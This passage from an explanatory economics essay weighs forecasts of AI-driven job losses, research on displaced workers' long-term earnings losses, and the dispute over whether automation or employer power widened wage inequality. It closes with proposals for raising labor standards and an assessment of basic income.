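Her claim about size also needs a qualification. The estimates she cites run from 5 to 15 million lost jobs, well below 22.5 million. But in May 2025, Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. With 170 million people in the labor force and 6.9 million already unemployed, that implies:

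| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase from November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 17 million | about 10 million |
| 15% | 25.5 million | about 19 million |
| 20% | 34 million | about 27 million |

The lower part of Amodei's range overlaps with Edwards's estimates, but the top exceeds the number of jobs lost in the pandemic by several million. His forecast passes the pandemic loss at an unemployment rate of about 17 percent. A stricter comparison uses the number of unemployed people in both cases. That number rose by 17.3 million between February and April 2020, less than the number of jobs lost, partly because many people who lost jobs did not look for new ones. By this measure, Amodei's forecast passes the pandemic increase at an unemployment rate of about 14 percent.

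Amodei repeated his warning about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Parmy Olson has since noticed him moderating his predictions, but he does not seem to have replaced the range of 10 to 20 percent.

Edwards's figures are jobs lost over several years, while Amodei's are people out of work at the same time, and this difference matters more than the difference in size. Suppose AI eliminated 15 million jobs over five years, or 250,000 a month, and everyone affected found work in three months. Only 750,000 more people would be unemployed at any one time, which would raise the unemployment rate by less than half a percentage point. With three-month searches, more than 3 million extra people would have to lose their jobs every month for unemployment to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range. His forecast makes more sense if displaced people take far longer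 to find work than they do now, and his main disagreement with Edwards is over whether they will.

### If AI can do the next job too

Past workers found other jobs because the machines that displaced them could do only certain things. A dial telephone exchange, for example, could connect calls but couldn't type letters or serve lunch.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, David Autor, whose earlier research compared computers with Chinese imports, and Neil Thompson consider what would happen if that stopped being true. They describe two possible futures. In one, AI creates work that nobody can yet imagine. This has plenty of precedent, since about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Even in that future, they expect the new work to go mostly to different people from those who lost the old work, much as it did after the telephone exchanges changed.

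In the more pessimistic future, AI can do any task better, faster and cheaper than a person. New products and services would still appear, but firms would use AI to supply those too. Economists often reply that people can find work even if a machine is better at everything, but that argument depends on the machine's time being scarce. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires one because her hours are limited and worth more in court. But if a firm can run another copy of an AI system for less than a person needs to live on, it has no reason to save the system for more valuable work and leave the rest to people.

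Most people would then have nothing to sell that anyone wanted to buy. Workers now receive roughly 60 percent of the value that rich economies produce, and Autor and Thompson doubt that the owners of the machines would share it generously. They also think a sharp fall in workers' share could cause a political crisis long before AI had replaced everyone.

They don't expect this soon. They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. Edwards's history can't rule out the pessimistic case. If that case were starting to come true, displaced workers would have more and more trouble finding any job. So far they haven't, since 65.7 percent were working again in the January 2024 survey and 66.1 percent in January 2026. But among those displaced from professional occupations, the share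 still looking for work has risen to 20.4 percent.

### What Edwards would do for people who are not rehired

Edwards designed her three tiers of unemployment benefit to reflect that most people find work quickly but a minority don't. Most states now offer a flat benefit for 26 weeks. She would let the length of each tier vary with the state of the labor market and the worker's age and experience, which fits the low reemployment rates of people over 55. In the long-term program, a counselor would help each person choose the most workable option. On Pitchfork Economics, she suggested that the government could buy people's houses at cost so that they could afford to move, and that former office workers could take accelerated degrees in teaching or nursing, as veterans did under the GI Bill, instead of an eight-week forklift course. Some evidence supports training people for occupations that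 are already short of workers. According to Quartz, Project QUEST, which prepared people for health care jobs, was still raising participants' earnings by more than $5,000 a year nine years after they enrolled.

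## What does automation do to wages and the quality of jobs?

Edwards expects most people who lose a job to AI to work again. She worries more about the quality of their next job because, as she told Pitchfork Economics, "the floor of the labor market sucks."

In her third column, from May 2026, Edwards divided the fall into pay, benefits and predictability. The top 10 percent of American workers earn about $250,000 a year on average, and the other 90 percent about $45,000. She put the ratio at almost 6 to 1, up from less than 4 to 1 before 1980 and 3 to 1 in 1950. For example, one worker earning $250,000 and nine earning $45,000 make $655,000 between them. If that total were split at the 1950 ratio, each of the nine would earn about $54,600, almost $10,000 more.

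Lower-paid jobs are also less likely to provide health insurance, retirement savings or paid leave, and the income from them is less steady. Edwards cited a Federal Reserve survey in which 42 percent of households with incomes under $25,000 said their income varied from month to month, as did 32 percent of those with incomes between $25,000 and $50,000. This is probably the Fed's annual Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking, which also counts people whose income varies only occasionally.

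The 6-to-1 ratio is a poor guide to how much a particular person's earnings will fall. Surgeons and chief executives pull up the average for the top 10 percent, while a bookkeeper earning $70,000 is in the other 90 percent and could still lose a lot. Measuring the loss requires tracking the earnings of people who lost their jobs.

### What displaced workers earn afterwards

The classic study is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). It used Pennsylvania's administrative records to follow people who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986, while it was in decline. The study compared them with workers who kept their jobs throughout, because comparing a worker's pay before and after she left would miss the raises she would have received if she had stayed.

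The long-term loss averaged 25 percent of earnings a year. Losses varied little by age and sex, and more by local labor market and the worker's old industry. Earnings began to slip before people left, and the losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms. Men who lost jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s had similar losses. According to Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021), they earned 30 percent less at first than colleagues who stayed, and still earned 20 percent less after 15 to 20 years.

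These were long-serving workers, who make up a small share of all layoffs, and many lost their jobs in a deep recession. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, showed how much that timing matters. They used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up men's losses over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounting later losses at 5 percent a year. The men were under 50 and had been in the job for at least three years, as NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* (2012) explains. They lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. A steady loss of about 11 percent a year would produce the first figure, and about 22 percent a year the second. So the Pennsylvania result seems to reflect a bad labor market, and a yearly loss nearer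 a tenth is a better guide to a good one.

None of these studies separates job losses caused by technology from other job losses. Two Goldman Sachs economists, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, tried to do this in April 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*, Fortune). They followed more than 20,000 people from two generations and identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. People who lost jobs in those occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many had moved down to more routine work, because the technology that eliminated their jobs had also made their skills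 less valuable. The method can't establish that technology caused each layoff, but it comes closer to Edwards's subject than the older research.

The table is based on an office worker who earns $60,000 and would have kept earning that, adjusted for inflation, for ten years. It leaves out taxes, benefits and raises.

| What happens to her | Earnings over ten years | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She keeps her job | $600,000 | none |
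| She is out of work for a year, then returns to her old pay | $540,000 | $60,000 |
| She finds a job in three months at 10% less | $526,500 | $73,500 |
| She finds a job in three months at 25% less | $438,750 | $161,250 |

The Goldman estimate implies a pay cut of roughly 10 percent if the gap opens at once, and the Pennsylvania figure is 25 percent. With either cut, she loses more money by returning to work quickly at lower pay than by going a whole year without work and then finding a job as good as her old one. With the 25 percent cut, she would lose $150,000 even if she started the new job the next day.

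This strongly supports Edwards on job quality, but it makes it much less reassuring that, as she observes, most unemployed people find work within a few months. In the surveys that found two-thirds of displaced workers back in a job, this woman would count as a success. Edwards's own unemployment program would also be of limited help, since even a generous benefit replaces pay only while someone is looking for work.

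### Whose losses count

Edwards also complains that people alarmed about office jobs paid little attention when machines replaced other workers. She told Platformer that people talk as if some workers are more special than others and displacement matters only when it happens to them.

The record supports Edwards's view. Economists had documented the Pennsylvania losses by 1993, and the country has still never had the kind of long-term unemployment program she wants. In the Goldman data, younger, college-educated and urban workers, who now attract the most concern, lost only about half as much over the decade as other workers displaced by technology.

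But the new alarm also has a less snobbish reason. According to Lichtenberg, those workers limited their losses by switching to more analytical occupations that technology complemented. If AI can do the analytical jobs too, graduates may lose that option and could start to fare more like the steelworkers.

### What widened the gap?

Edwards attributes the gap between good and bad jobs to power. She told Platformer that unions and the breakup of monopolies ended the concentration of wealth in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, and that a high corporate income tax once kept profits reasonable and left workers with more. She thinks all of these tools still work, and that rich people and companies weakened them because they work.

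Other economists give technology a much larger role. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) estimated how much of the growth in American wage inequality since 1980 came from task displacement, which is when machines take over tasks that a group of workers used to do. They sorted workers into detailed groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex. They measured each group's exposure using the fall in labor's share of income in automating industries and the share of the group's work in those industries that was routine. Men without degrees who mostly did routine factory work would be much more exposed than women with postgraduate degrees.

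A welder who loses his factory job may then compete with warehouse workers and hold down their pay, so comparing the wages of the two groups isn't enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated which groups compete for the same work. Taking this competition into account, they attributed 52 percent of the rise in inequality between groups to automation.

Of those 52 points, 42 come from weaker demand for the exposed groups. The other 10 come from the loss of rents, the economists' term for pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a factory pays a machine operator $27 an hour, and she could earn at most $20 elsewhere. If a machine can do her work for $24, the factory saves $3 an hour by replacing her, and she loses $7. The economy is $4 an hour worse off, because it now spends $24 on a machine to free someone whose work is worth $20 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the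 jobs lost to automation had paid, on average, about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere, the same premium as in this example.

By their estimate, replacing people in well-paid jobs for this reason canceled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation between 1980 and 2016. Edwards hasn't discussed the study in her writing on AI, but it offers an explanation for her claim that AI threatens good jobs. The better a job pays relative to the alternatives, the more an employer saves by automating it.

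Acemoglu and Restrepo compared demographic groups, so their 52 percent leaves out the growing pay gap between a chief executive and an engineer of the same age and education. The 52 percent therefore does not apply to Edwards's 6-to-1 ratio, which includes that gap.

### The case that employers' power did it

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank where Edwards once worked, has published the fullest version of her side of the argument. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argued that technology has raised living standards and that policy kept typical workers from getting more of the benefit. Congress let inflation erode the minimum wage, employers fought unions with little resistance from government, and policymakers tolerated long periods of high unemployment.

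Much of their case rests on how hard it is to change jobs. A worker may have to rearrange childcare, switch health insurance and accept a longer commute, and an employer who knows this can pay less than the work is worth. Wages can then settle anywhere within a range, and unions and minimum wages help determine where. Bivens and Zipperer argue that this is why studies often find no significant loss of jobs after large increases in the minimum wage. In a perfectly competitive market, by contrast, a firm that underpaid its staff would lose them, so a large change in relative wages must come from a change in the supply of workers or the demand for them. Economists who assume such a market therefore look for a technology that shifted demand.

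They have several pieces of evidence:

- In the late 1990s the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, yet low unemployment brought healthy wage growth for most workers.
- The pay advantage of college graduates stopped growing around 2010, although computers kept improving.
- After the pandemic, some economists predicted that automation would hurt low-paid workers, but a shortage of labor raised their wages instead.
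- Since 2000, the employment rate of Americans with only a high school education has fallen sharply, while their counterparts in other rich countries, which had access to the same technology, saw no such fall.

This evidence is persuasive against the idea that technology alone sets wages, but less so against Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument. A tight labor market can raise everyone's pay while automation still holds back the most exposed groups relative to the rest, and comparing all graduates with all nongraduates can miss that. Bivens and Zipperer also wrote that people who blame technology for inequality invariably assume competitive markets. That is no longer true, since the 2025 study assumes that many jobs pay more than they would in a competitive market.

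Acemoglu and Restrepo's strongest evidence is that wage losses within each exposed group were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where people with unusually good jobs for their education tend to be. This pattern held after allowing for minimum wages. If demand for a group had simply fallen, its members' wages should all have dropped by similar proportions. Union decline is harder to separate from automation, because it would also remove the best jobs available to people without degrees, often in the same factories. The cleanest test would compare groups that lost similar shares of their tasks to machines but had very different degrees of union decline.

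The two accounts are more compatible than either side's rhetoric suggests. Unions and bargaining are among the reasons some jobs pay rents. Bivens and Zipperer point out that workers who leave a unionized industry have little chance of finding another union job, because unions have organized so few new workplaces. So a union may have made the job good, a machine may have eliminated it, and weak labor law may explain why the next one pays so much less. Technology can also shift power directly. Bivens and Zipperer describe how companies now use tracking devices in trucks, originally meant to enforce drivers' rest breaks, to avoid paying for time when the cargo isn't moving. A strong union could have used the same records to demand pay for hours spent waiting at a port.

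EPI (2026) still holds that policy mattered far more than technology. It said at an event in May that opinion had been moving toward this view until AI came along.

Edwards told Platformer in June that the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits, was at "absolute lows," roughly its 1929 level, while corporate profits were at their highest in a century. Automation and stronger employers would both reduce the labor share, so it can't settle the dispute.

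### Raising the floor

Edwards wants to improve the jobs at the bottom so that falling into one does less harm. On Pitchfork Economics she said she would start with rules the government could change within about a month, giving employers a year to adapt. These include a higher minimum wage, paid sick days and vacation, overtime pay for more white-collar workers, and limits on unpredictable shifts. In her column she added easier union organizing, bargaining across whole industries, paid family leave, retirement accounts that don't depend on an employer, free childcare, and automatic enrollment in Medicaid for every American.

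She notes that states have already tried much of this. By her count, 34 states or territories have a minimum wage above the federal one, 19 states require paid sick days and 13 have public paid leave, and all of them still have jobs and businesses. She would have the government pay for childcare, while private providers, community centers and churches continued to run it. She would raise the money through the tax system, starting with the estate tax and the $2.3 trillion a year that she says deductions, credits and other exceptions cost the Treasury.

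Acemoglu and Restrepo's work suggests, however, that a higher minimum wage or mandatory sick pay could encourage some firms to automate, because anything that makes a worker more expensive to employ also makes a machine more attractive. The risk is smaller where employers have been holding wages below what the work is worth. It is also smaller for health insurance and childcare that the government funds through income or estate taxes, because these benefits don't add to the cost of hiring. This is a good argument for putting the publicly funded half of Edwards's list first, though she would begin with the labor rules because they are quicker.

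### Why not basic income?

Sam Altman has argued that if AI makes millions of people unemployable, the government will have to give them money. Edwards objects to the premise, and she thinks cash wouldn't fix the underlying problems. She told Platformer that childcare costs $24,000 a year and there isn't enough of it. A rich family can still get childcare despite the shortage, but a payment of $10,000 or $20,000 wouldn't let most families do so, and health care and housing would remain just as expensive. She suspects AI executives like basic income because it would calm people down without reducing the executives' wealth.

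Edwards is kinder to an older version of basic income, which she traces to the civil rights leaders Martin Luther King Jr., Bayard Rustin and A. Philip Randolph. It was meant to give workers more power, and that aim is the basis of the best reply to her. A worker with no savings has to take the first job she is offered, however bad. If she has a guaranteed income, she can turn it down, and employers who need staff must then offer better pay or steadier hours. The political philosopher Karl Widerquist calls this the power to say no. A basic income would also reach people whom labor standards miss, such as a parent caring for a child at home or a graduate who has never been hired. On this view, a basic income is itself a way of raising the floor, and a government could also fund childcare.

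Edwards answers that the money is limited. Paying $10,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $2.7 trillion before counting any savings or taxes to recover it, compared with the $1.6 trillion she cites for Social Security. Yet $10,000 is well short of what most people need to live on, so it would let a displaced office worker search longer for a job but not refuse bad ones indefinitely. A next job with health insurance and sick pay would protect that worker more.
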